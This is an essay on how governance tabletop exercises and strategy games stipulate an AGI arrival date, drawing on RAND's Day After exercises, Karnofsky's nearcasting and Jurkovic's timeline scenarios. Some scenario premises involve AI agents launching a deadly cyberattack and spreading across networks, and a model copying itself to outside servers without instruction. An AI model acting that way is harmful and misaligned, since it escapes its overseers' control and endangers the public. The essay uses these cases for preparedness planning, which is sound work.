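# Fixing an Assumed AGI Arrival Date in Governance Exercises and Strategy Games

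## What it means to fix an arrival date

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, ran a tabletop exercise for officials, former officials and analysts, set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND told them that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted power, water and vehicles across the United States. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks. They had two hours in total to decide what to advise the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

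RAND assumed such a crisis would come by then, without predicting that it would, so that the group could discuss what to do. Many governance exercises and strategy games about advanced AI work this way. The designers decide in advance that artificial general intelligence, or a crisis caused by AI close to it, arrives by a certain time, called the stipulated date. They then study how governments, companies and policies perform.

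### Terms

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require at least human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others stress how fast such a system could go on to surpass people. Two exercises can therefore assume the same arrival date but mean different things by AGI, so a designer has to write down the definition next to the date. In a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) still call AGI hypothetical.

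Transformative AI is a looser idea, defined by its effects. It means AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. A system that automated most scientific research but was very bad at running a shop might be transformative without being AGI. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, spread over many years even when they quote a single year.

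A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which participants play decision-makers facing an unfolding scenario. A run is one group playing the exercise once (RAND's Los Angeles scenario had four runs). The facilitator presents the scenario, leads the session and decides the consequences of the players' actions.

Lead time is the time between the start of the exercise's story and the stipulated arrival, and it is the only time players have to build anything. People easily confuse it with the time between today and that arrival. RAND's story opens 12 to 18 months in the future, but the attack is already under way, so the players have no lead time. A game whose story starts today and puts AGI three years off gives its players three years.

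### Supposing a date and forecasting one

Fixing an arrival date in an exercise means assuming that AGI arrives on that date and examining what follows. The exercise designer wants to learn about P(outcome | arrival at date *t*), the probability of an outcome given that arrival. A forecaster instead estimates P(arrival at date *t*), the probability of the arrival itself. The conditional probability can be high or low whatever the probability of arrival is.

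In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if, within a few years, a leading company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Because the announcement is stipulated, a senator can try to answer the question, or discover that there is no answer, without first deciding how likely the announcement is.

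Exercises on subjects other than AI use the same device. The forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* cites five exercises that the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, ran in May and June 2024 with 175 participants. All five assumed that an authoritarian candidate had won the presidency. The organisers said explicitly that they were not predicting who would win.

It can make sense to fix a date that is probably wrong, partly because any single date is probably wrong. Someone who spreads their probability over twenty years gives no one year very much, so if designers could stipulate only likely dates, they would have none to choose from. Forecasters face the same problem when they write a scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, giving their best guess at how superhuman AI would come about and aiming for predictive accuracy. But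 2027 was only their modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note to the page saying so, to prevent misunderstandings.

The other reason is that some preparation takes little effort compared with the harm of being caught without it. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through laws passed ahead of time. They expect policy to form in response to incidents, in which case a plan prepared in advance would be useful. A modest chance that the crisis will occur is enough to justify an afternoon of officials' time. Justifying a new agency with a budget takes a much higher chance, and someone then has to produce an actual forecast, which stipulating a date only postpones.

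Some dates are also the result of a recommended plan, rather than a forecast or a neutral supposition. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues recommend a plan under which humanity deliberately delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. A designer who borrowed that year as a stipulated date would be assuming, without noticing, that the plan had worked.

### Holding the date constant

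How things turn out depends on when AGI arrives, on who is acting and through what institutions, and on the policies in force. Counting institutions with the actors who work through them, this is

outcome = f(date, actors, policies).

Suppose one group plays a game in which AGI arrives in two years, under a hawkish government with no regulation, and another plays one in which it arrives in eight years, under a cautious government with a strong regulator. If the second group does better, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Fixing the date removes one of those differences. If the organizers also fix the actors, any remaining difference in results comes from the policies, apart from ordinary variation between groups of people. That variation can be large. One of RAND's four groups consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had only one among a dozen participants.

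The designer learns the shape of f at one value of the date this way. For example, a designer might compare two policies. The first sets up an emergency team that uses powers the government already has and can start within months. The second creates a licensing agency with its own inspectors, which takes five years to pass into law, staff and get working. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

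| Policy | AGI arrives in 2 years | AGI arrives in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 6 | 5 |
| Licensing agency | 1 | 8 |

The results of an exercise set two years ahead will favor the emergency team by a wide margin, while those of an exercise set eight years ahead will favor the agency. Both conclusions are right, but they are date-dependent, meaning they would change if AGI arrived earlier or later. Running the exercise more times at the two-year date would make that result more certain but wouldn't show which option does better at eight years.

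The blank column matters when someone has to choose between the team and the agency. Let *p* be the probability of the early date, and suppose the later date is the only alternative. The emergency team's expected score is 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + *p*, and the agency's is *p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 7*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 3/8, and the agency scores higher below that. So a minister who thinks the early date has a 30% chance should build the agency, even if every run of a well-made two-year exercise favoured the team.

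One date is enough to compare policies in the special case where f splits into a sum, g(date) + h(actors, policies), because moving the date then changes every score by the same amount and the better policy stays better. People who generalise from a single date are assuming something like this, usually without saying so. For some questions the assumption is fair. For example, whether anyone in government has the authority to order a data centre shut down at three in the morning probably matters about as much in 2028 as in 2034. The assumption is hard to defend for anything that takes years to build.

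Researchers can also vary the conditions instead of fixing them. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under levels of disruption ranging from mild shocks to a theoretical economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which people below a certain income receive money from the state. The paper varies severity rather than dates, but the same approach can be applied to dates. Covering many conditions tends to mean examining each in less depth, and a group of senior officials rarely has time for more than one.

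### Three formats

The Los Angeles case is a short crisis exercise, a format that lasts a couple of hours and, in RAND's version, needs no preparation from the players. The scenario has two turns, and the situation usually gets worse in the second. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used this format with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members after criminals had exploited a government-backed AI model. A fixed date fits this format best because the critical event happens before play starts, so the players can't change its timing.

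In a multi-turn strategy game, players run rival governments and companies over months or years of story time, and each turn starts from the results of the last. Examples include Intelligence Rising, which simulates races between AI developers, and the tabletop game from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. These games can show things that a two-hour crisis meeting can't, such as an agreement that holds for two turns and collapses in the third. They also make the stipulated date harder to maintain, because a team that spends heavily on chips or signs a treaty to pause will expect arrival to move, and the facilitator needs to have an answer prepared.

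A written scenario with branches has no players, so nobody in it can do anything the writers hadn't thought of. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Afterwards they wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises, giving the finished text a "race" branch and a "slowdown" branch. The branches share a past and differ in what people decide, which helps hold other things constant, but because the same people wrote both, comparing them can only show what the writers already believed about cause and effect. A written scenario can also draw on an exercise with players. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a full-day exercise that CIGI held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

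### The "Day After" method

Short crisis exercises have a long history. RAND helped develop modern wargaming in the 1950s to think through wars with weapons nobody had yet fought with. By the 1980s, some of its researchers wanted games to work more like experiments. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) described an attempt to make war games controlled enough that analysts could change one important variable and see what difference it made.

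The "Day After" method followed in the early 1990s. In *The Day After 2*, a critical history of such exercises, Lawson (2026) traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND first used the method in *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), which examined the spread of nuclear weapons for the US Air Force. The study had four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people took part in at least one.

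The researchers explained why they had rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only the people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because there was no way to draw a random sample. A two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, would have tested the players' ideas against an opponent, but each game might have gone differently, making it impossible to compare the groups' strategies. The researchers therefore gave every group the same crisis, with the drawback that the adversary followed a script.

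Each exercise had three steps. In the first, "the day of", teams of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president while the nuclear situation in some region worsened, and wrote a memo on what to do. In the second, "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon in the same crisis, and the teams wrote another memo. In the third, "the day before", the teams went back months or years and considered what the United States could adopt now to make the crisis less likely or less damaging.

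The method deliberately goes back in time at the end. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), who applied it to cyberattacks in *Strategic Information Warfare*, explain that the third step should get people to propose an agenda for action while the problems of the first two steps are still fresh in their minds. Their scenario was a crisis with Iran around the year 2000, about five years ahead. They had considered four scenarios dated from 1998 to 2005, because they thought no single one could show every side of the problem. They chose the Persian Gulf over the closest alternative, a Chinese move on Taiwan around 2005, partly because senior players would find the setting familiar and the time frame more immediate. They therefore picked a plausible date that suited the players, without claiming that 2000 was the most likely year.

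RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995, and Molander and colleagues revised it as they went. This was sensible for working out a new subject, but it made the sessions less comparable, and comparability had been the reason for using a common scenario. They also noticed that most groups came to see the threat as more serious over the session. Participants may have been learning, since many had arrived knowing little about the subject. But the designers had also deliberately packed the most severe threats they could find into one short period, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the two explanations.

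That result bears on Lawson's main complaint, that journalists and policymakers treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. He was responding to a report by Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. By Lawson's account, the companies are rehearsing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, that they expect within 6 to 12 months. A company that expects the event it rehearses has made a forecast and should provide evidence for it. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile, but he objects when an exercise's supposition is later treated as a prediction. The 1995 sessions suggest that even participants can make this mistake. The war in RAND's scenario did not happen in 2000. This counts against anyone who had cited the exercise as a warning about that year, but hardly at all against its advice to put one office in charge and find out which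 systems were vulnerable.

RAND's AGI exercises keep the first two steps, but only some runs include the third, in which players go back to the day before. Omitting it matters because the arrival date has little effect in the first two steps, where players can only use what already exists. In the third step, the date determines how long a policy has to take effect, which is about five years in the exercise on Iran and 12 to 18 months in the one on Los Angeles. A licensing agency that takes five years to build might just be ready for the Iran crisis, but it would be too late for the one in Los Angeles.

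## Deciding whether a question calls for a fixed date

The arrival date determines how long players have to prepare, so a designer should decide whether the question needs a fixed date before choosing one. Much of the argument for assuming a near date comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2022. He used the term "nearcasting" for answering strategic questions about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world much like today's.

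### Karnofsky's case for nearcasting

When making grants, Karnofsky often couldn't tell which would help. Many actions that look good on one theory of how AI will develop look harmful on another. A funder who mainly fears careless developers wants everyone to slow down, while one who mainly fears that the wrong country will build advanced AI first may want its own country to speed up. Choosing between them depends on questions such as how serious the threat is from AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Karnofsky found such questions hard to answer about a technology that might be any number of decades away.

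He adapted the name from nowcasting. The election site FiveThirtyEight, for example, used to nowcast who would win if people voted that day, which is easier than projecting who will win on election day. The comparison gives nearcasting a bit too much credit, since election forecasters can check their methods against real elections every couple of years.

The argument begins with the claim that people can easily picture a near arrival. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably come from methods that companies already use, and the companies, agencies and laws involved will mostly be familiar. Participants can then debate what an existing regulator would do with its current powers, whereas in a scenario set thirty years ahead they would have to invent the regulator first.

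People can also use an answer for the near case as a starting point for the later one. Once they have decided what would be best in today's world, they can ask how the later world will differ and whether each difference changes the answer.

Karnofsky also thinks near AGI arrival dates deserve extra attention in their own right. They leave the least time to react, so thinking done in advance is worth more. They would surprise the most people, which makes the few already paying attention unusually useful.

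Finally, people can repeat a nearcast periodically and see how their answers change. Karnofsky suspects they would learn more this way than by endlessly refining a plan for AI thirty years off. He says strategists have few other feedback loops, though he doesn't claim this one is good. Repetition can show that an answer depended on circumstances that have since changed, but not that any answer was right.

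### A company a year from transformative AI

Karnofsky's nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people approving or disapproving of the results, and it understands little about how the models work internally. AI has many new commercial uses but can't yet fully automate research, and the world economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year, Karnofsky's definition of explosive growth.

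Magma can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer before any competitor deploys a similar, less safe one. This gives its leaders a decision to make, but the assumption may be too generous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

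Karnofsky assumes that transformative AI is a year away and that the world has hardly changed, and he admits that these assumptions fit together awkwardly because they require a very abrupt change. He expects takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, to be faster than most people imagine, but not quite that fast. He still assumes an abrupt change, partly because one big decision about whether to deploy a very powerful system is easier to analyse than the twentieth decision of the year about a system slightly more dangerous than the last. He also thinks an early arrival would probably bring a faster takeoff.

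A governance exercise built on the same assumptions is just as abrupt. The players face AGI with today's ministries and laws, whereas in a slower takeoff they might have had several smaller scares to learn from. If they do badly, part of the reason may be that the exercise gave them no chance to learn this way. The problem is smaller in an exercise written now than in one written in 2022, because today's world already includes AI that noticeably speeds up AI research.

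### Objections to assuming a near date

Karnofsky raises the objection that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look pretty silly in some respects later. But he thinks the evidence against futurists is weaker than people suppose, partly because earlier ones rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. He also thinks sensible work on a neglected question can be valuable without an established method. Some things are also easier to predict than others. It is reasonable to predict that the world will be warmer in a few decades, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Karnofsky generally trusts predictions about what technology will be able to do more than predictions about which products people will use or how they will live.

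Forecasters have since misjudged the technology too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost all had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. This is only indirect evidence about nearcasting, because those forecasters were predicting dates, while a nearcaster only assumes one.

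A more practical worry is that the exercise prepares people for an improbable date. Karnofsky's point about reaction time partly answers this. Someone deciding where to spend effort should multiply the probability of each case by how much preparation would improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and that preparing now would raise the chance of a good outcome in that case by 6 percentage points. If AGI arrives later, the same work adds only half a point, because by then many other people will have worked on the problem, perhaps with AI doing much of the analysis. The early case contributes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points and the late case 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the early case should get slightly more of the effort even though it is less likely.

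That result depends heavily on the 6. If AGI arrives very soon, there may be little that anyone outside a few companies can do about it, and preparation might add only half a point there too. The late case would then win easily. The discount on late arrivals is also uncertain, since anyone who gives the later work only an even chance of happening should cut the value of today's work by about half, rather than to almost nothing. Two people can therefore agree about the probability of early arrival and still disagree about whether to run the exercise. (The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning across a broad spread of dates.)

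Early arrival is also harder to dismiss than it was in 2022. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), the more sceptical guest, Ege Erdil, gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, although his median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%.

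AGI may also not arrive at a single moment that can be dated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants broadly agreed that the risks don't depend on a single milestone. The risks grow as AI systems get better at reasoning, act more independently and contribute more to research, and speakers expected these abilities to develop unevenly. If this is right, an exercise that opens with the arrival of AGI may teach officials to wait for an announcement that never comes.

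The same participants still wanted the government to run wargames and write contingency plans. They saw these as no-regret actions, worth taking whichever possibility proves true, and thought such planning didn't require predicting that AGI was imminent. They also wanted definitions based on what systems can do, such as automating research and development or working alone for long periods. A designer can fix the date on which a system first does one of these things, or on which a particular incident happens, and leave AGI undated. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about self-improving AI in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that it is useful to talk about the point at which the process has clearly begun, even though it won't start at an exact time.

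A fixed date works when somebody has to make a decision on a particular day. It doesn't help much with harms that build up slowly. A benefits agency might hand a little more of its casework to AI each month, until nobody on the staff could do the job without it. A designer could stage the day the agency notices, but the decisions that mattered would have been made years earlier, and each would have been too small to bring before a minister.

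### Jurkovic's 2027 assumption

At the end of 2024, Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on short timelines and helped run a wargame about them, assumed an arrival date for AGI when advising people who wanted to make AI safer. He used his median date, 2027, and defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He said he wouldn't spend time arguing for the date and moved directly to what it implied.

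In his story, AI agents handle coding tasks lasting several days by the end of 2026, do most of the work at the leading companies from 2027, and reach AGI by the end of that year. He concluded that the priority before 2027 was to find safe ways of handing research over to AI agents. The only work that mattered was work that had to be finished before AGI, because AGI could do the rest. Anyone planning to do one thing as preparation for another should try to do the second thing now.

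Jurkovic believed in his date, so he was forecasting as well as stipulating. But somebody who expected AGI in 2045 could still check whether his advice follows from a 2027 arrival. Some of it clearly depends on the date. For example, spending a year at an ordinary company to get a better job afterwards is a good plan with twenty years left but a poor one with three.

The forecasts behind the assumption have shifted in both directions. Around the start of 2026, Jurkovic moved his median to the end of 2029, though he said his recommendations still stood. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks other prominent forecasters, several of whom also moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone in that group who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again.

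Then in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) responded with forecasts of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious, putting the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below even, and he worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

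As of December 2026, AGI arriving in 2027 is somewhere between a sensible central guess and an early but realistic possibility. A designer who dropped a 2027 exercise in January, when Jurkovic no longer expected AGI in 2027, would have wanted to reinstate it by November.

The political half of the story has been less accurate. In Jurkovic's scenario, the US government locks down the leading companies in late 2026, with oversight close to nationalisation, and part of his advice was about how to do this well. Nothing like it had happened by early December. He also thinks he overestimated how much public attention AI would get in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in the summer of 2026, it likewise counted public attention as its biggest error.

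Two scenarios are a small sample, but they are some of the better evidence on whether people can reason about this kind of hypothetical. The scenarios were more accurate about the technology than about how governments and the public would respond, and that response is what a governance exercise is about. This is a reason to let players decide what the government does instead of writing it into the scenario, although the players will be guessing too.

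Jurkovic has since repeated the exercise in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), where he puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. He now recommends that most people without technical skills try to bring about a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. They could persuade the companies directly, lobby California, or lobby Washington if there is a major incident. He thinks most of them are doing work that will produce results too late. In both posts, he prioritizes keeping the first automated researchers under control.

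This is close to the repetition Karnofsky had in mind, but the time remaining fell from three years to roughly one and the world changed as well, so nobody can tell from the two posts how much of the new advice is due to each. A cleaner experiment would keep the time remaining at one year and update only the state of the world.

### A test for the question

Before fixing a date, a designer can ask whether the best answer to the question would change if AGI arrived five years later and the rest of the exercise stayed the same. One date is enough if the answer would stay much the same, as it would for most decisions taken at or after arrival, but it will be misleading if the answer would change because players had longer to build things. An exercise with a fixed arrival date also can't answer a question whose answer is itself a date.

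A fixed date suits the question of who may order a company to shut down a model. In one scenario, a company discovers that its newest model has copied itself to outside servers without instruction. Jurkovic gives a 25% chance that there will be public reports of such an event by July 2027, so players needn't find it far-fetched. They have to establish whether the chief executive can act alone, whether any official can compel the company, under which law and on what evidence, and who cuts the power. If arrival moves from 2027 to 2032, the people in these jobs will change, but any gap in legal powers will remain unless someone legislates in between. Fixing the date also stops players from avoiding the problem by proposing a new law.

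Some of what happens in the session will still depend on the date. By 2032 hospitals and banks may rely on the model, and an official might hesitate much longer to use the same power. The exercise is therefore better evidence of who has authority than of how quickly they would act. Separate questions about the company's own servers and the copies elsewhere would also help, because Jurkovic thinks that after such an escape there would be an even chance that the company couldn't be sure it had caught every copy.

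Suppose a government wants to know what to build first. Two of the options from the Capitol meeting were a trusted channel for AI companies to report incidents and a government capacity to test models independently. Suppose also that one small team has to set up both, one after the other, and that the channel takes one year and a testing laboratory takes three (both times are invented).

| AGI arrives after | Channel first | Laboratory first |
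|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Channel ready | Nothing ready |
| 3 years | Channel ready | Laboratory ready |
| 4 years | Both ready | Both ready |

If AGI is two years away, the channel should come first. With three years, it depends on which is worth more, and with four, the order makes no difference by the time AGI arrives. The best order therefore depends on the arrival date, as does the choice between the emergency team and the licensing agency. The date also affects how long to keep investing, since a ten-year programme to train inspectors will look like a waste in any exercise that ends after two years.

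Mowshowitz's standard for plans is more useful here than a single date. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later. In the table, building the channel first never leaves the government with nothing, and it is the worse choice only if AGI arrives after about three years and the laboratory is worth more. A designer can also drop the stipulated arrival and use several futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for policymakers in *Advanced AI*, and the futures they explored include one in which AI's capabilities level off, which an exercise that assumes AGI arrives would rule out.

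The remaining question is when to begin. If the government starts the three-year laboratory now, it will be ready in three years, and if it waits a year, it will be ready in four. Waiting does harm only if AGI arrives between those two points. Let *q* be the probability of that, *L* the loss from facing AGI without the laboratory, and *c* what the government saves by waiting. Ignoring anything it might learn in the meantime, it should begin now if

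*qL* > *c*.

If the loss would be twenty times the saving, the break-even point is a 5% chance of arrival in that one year. A designer who stipulates arrival in three and a half years has set *q* to 1, so the players will conclude that the government must start immediately. If the designer stipulates two years or six, *q* is 0 and waiting does no harm, because the laboratory will be too late in the first case and in time in the second, whatever the government does. In each case, the chosen date determines the answer. An estimate of *q* has to come from someone's forecast of AGI timelines, but the exercise can help estimate *L* by showing how badly a group copes when it has no laboratory to call.

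## Choosing the date and describing the world at that date

A designer who fixes an arrival date still has to decide what arrives, how much lead time the players get, and how the world by then differs from today's. Settling these in order helps because each answer limits the next. For example, if arrival is only months away, the world can't have changed very much.

### Defining what arrives

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If a designer had written "AGI arrives in 2028" on a scenario sheet without defining AGI, any player could have replied that it was already here.

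A scenario sheet that defines AGI by a test score also needs to specify the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It would therefore meet a 90% threshold only with the second.

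Designers can avoid some of this by dating something narrower than AGI. In early 2026, METR ran a game about its own work. Thomas Kwa, the researcher who designed it, specified a capability level at which AI succeeds half the time at well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. Shamir and colleagues specified a product, a government-backed model they called FlowGPT, which criminals exploit in their exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND scenario set in Los Angeles that specifies only the crisis, so the players never have to settle whether the AI agents behind the attack count as AGI.

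A new AI capability, a product that uses it and a crisis it causes can come many months apart. A company might have a capability internally in March, sell it in September and cause an accident with it the following spring. Using one arrival date for all three removes a year in which a regulator might have noticed something. The best date depends on whose decisions the exercise is about. An exercise about a company's internal safety decisions should date the capability, since most of those decisions are over by the time the product goes on sale. For an exercise about ministers, the date of an incident may be a better choice, since they are more likely to meet about one.

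In some exercises, the subject is uncertainty about what has arrived. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion on an attempt to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. These differences are useful for studying how officials handle a claim they can't verify, but they would be a defect in an exercise meant to compare policies, because players at the same table would be answering different questions.

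### Setting the lead time

RAND and METR both worked with AI that they placed 12 to 18 months away, but their players didn't get that long to prepare.

| Exercise | When the story opens | What players face | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 12 to 18 months after the session | An attack by AI agents | None |
| Two Moonshots, first turn | 12 to 18 months after the session | A Chinese plan to reach AGI within 12 months | Up to 12 months |
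| Two Moonshots, second turn | Later in the same story | An American company's claim to have AGI | None, if the claim is true |
| METR's game | The present | AI with a 200-hour time horizon, already at work | None |

RAND wants a list of what players wish they had, so having no lead time suits it. A designer who wants players to choose between measures needs a lead time longer than the quickest measure takes to set up, and preferably shorter than the slowest takes, so that players can't have everything. By setting the lead time, the designer decides which measures can be ready, and should tell readers so when presenting the results.

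Near dates are common outside RAND as well. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise that a Washington think tank ran with members of two committees of the House of Representatives, opened in summer 2027. (Some designers also speed up the story itself, as in Intelligence Rising, a deliberately fast game that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) studied using facilitators' experience of 43 sessions.)

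Whatever the designer chooses, the sheet should give an actual date. RAND's sessions began in spring 2025, so 12 to 18 months ahead means roughly spring to autumn 2026. But the scenario summary by Smith and colleagues puts the first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, well under a year away. The discrepancy hardly matters in a story that opens with the attack, but it would matter a great deal if players were deciding whether to start a nine-month project.

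### What else the date decides

Suppose a designer moves arrival from December 2028 to February 2029 because the later date looks tidier on the timeline. A new American president takes office in January, so the move unintentionally changes the players from an outgoing cabinet whose successors have already been chosen to newcomers, some still waiting for the Senate to confirm them.

The date also affects how the designer describes the companies. If it is a few months away, the designer can name today's leading developers and be roughly right. Further out, the names matter less than the gap between first and second place, because the gap determines whether the leader can wait without being overtaken. Karnofsky's imaginary company had a decision to make only because he gave it a lead of 6 to 24 months. Shamir and colleagues closed the gap in the second turn of their exercise, when another developer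 released a model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safeguards and with weights (the files that contain the trained model) that anyone could download. The government had gained some influence over the first developer by funding it, but after the release that influence was of very little use.

The distribution of chips is easier to predict over short periods because chip factories take years to build. A government can change its export rules in a few weeks, but it can't create a new supply of chips by next year. An exercise set one year ahead can therefore use today's distribution of computing power almost unchanged, along with the bargaining power it gives each country. For an exercise set eight years ahead, the designer has to make up the distribution, and a player representing China will reasonably want to know why the designer chose it.

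Security is easier to forget. If a foreign intelligence service can steal the leading model's weights, a nominal 12-month lead may amount to only a few weeks, and many plans for using the lead carefully no longer make sense. Companies need time to change their staff and buildings to improve security, so a near date means roughly today's security. By a later date, security could be much better, or it could be unchanged while thieves have become much more capable.

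The designer also has to make assumptions about public opinion, which *AI 2027* and Jurkovic's story both misjudged. These assumptions will affect what players propose, since a minister is more likely to consider closing data centres if they think voters are frightened rather than indifferent.

These conditions depend on why AGI arrived when it did, as well as on the year. In *AI 2040*, where the delay is deliberate, all AI research is public and dozens of companies around the world have caught up with the leaders. Superintelligence might also come in 2040 because a war destroyed the chip factories, in which case research would probably be secret and few companies would be left. A policy that worked in one of these worlds could easily fail in the other. A designer who picks a distant date therefore needs to explain what happened in the years before it, whereas for a date next year it is usually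 enough to say that progress continued.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has used a near date more than most organizations. In October 2025, when RAND published the first report in its Day After AGI series, its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, or about 13 people per two-hour session. He said reports on other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, were still to come. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

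Each session has 10 to 16 players. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. In each turn, an expert briefs the players and takes questions, and the facilitator then leads them through objectives, options and consequences. At the end, the players review their first recommendations. Notetakers record what the players argued about, what they wished they had and which plans they thought somebody should have written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different runs.

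Smith and colleagues briefly explain that they set the story 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving so quickly that people want to know what a crisis could look like soon. The format probably needs a near date anyway. Participants arrive unprepared and have two hours, so they can't first learn the politics of 2035, and much of what a former deputy secretary can contribute is knowledge of how departments work now.

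Players must also assume that technology and geopolitics haven't changed significantly, that known vulnerabilities are about as bad as they are today, and that American politics has much the same tone. Anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is in the current year.

Assuming that technology is much the same as today saves a lot of explaining, but it fits poorly with a story in which AI agents spread through the world's networks and take over factories, because the attacker has the AI of some later year while the government has this year's. The assumption also went out of date quickly. For the earliest sessions, it covered a period ending in autumn 2026, and by then Huang and Brockman were saying that AGI had arrived.

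#### Robot Insurgency

Fifty people took part in the four runs. In the first turn they didn't know who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so in every run some players called for investment in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

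The players also looked for no-regret actions, which here meant steps worth taking whoever the attacker was. They named

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications,
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

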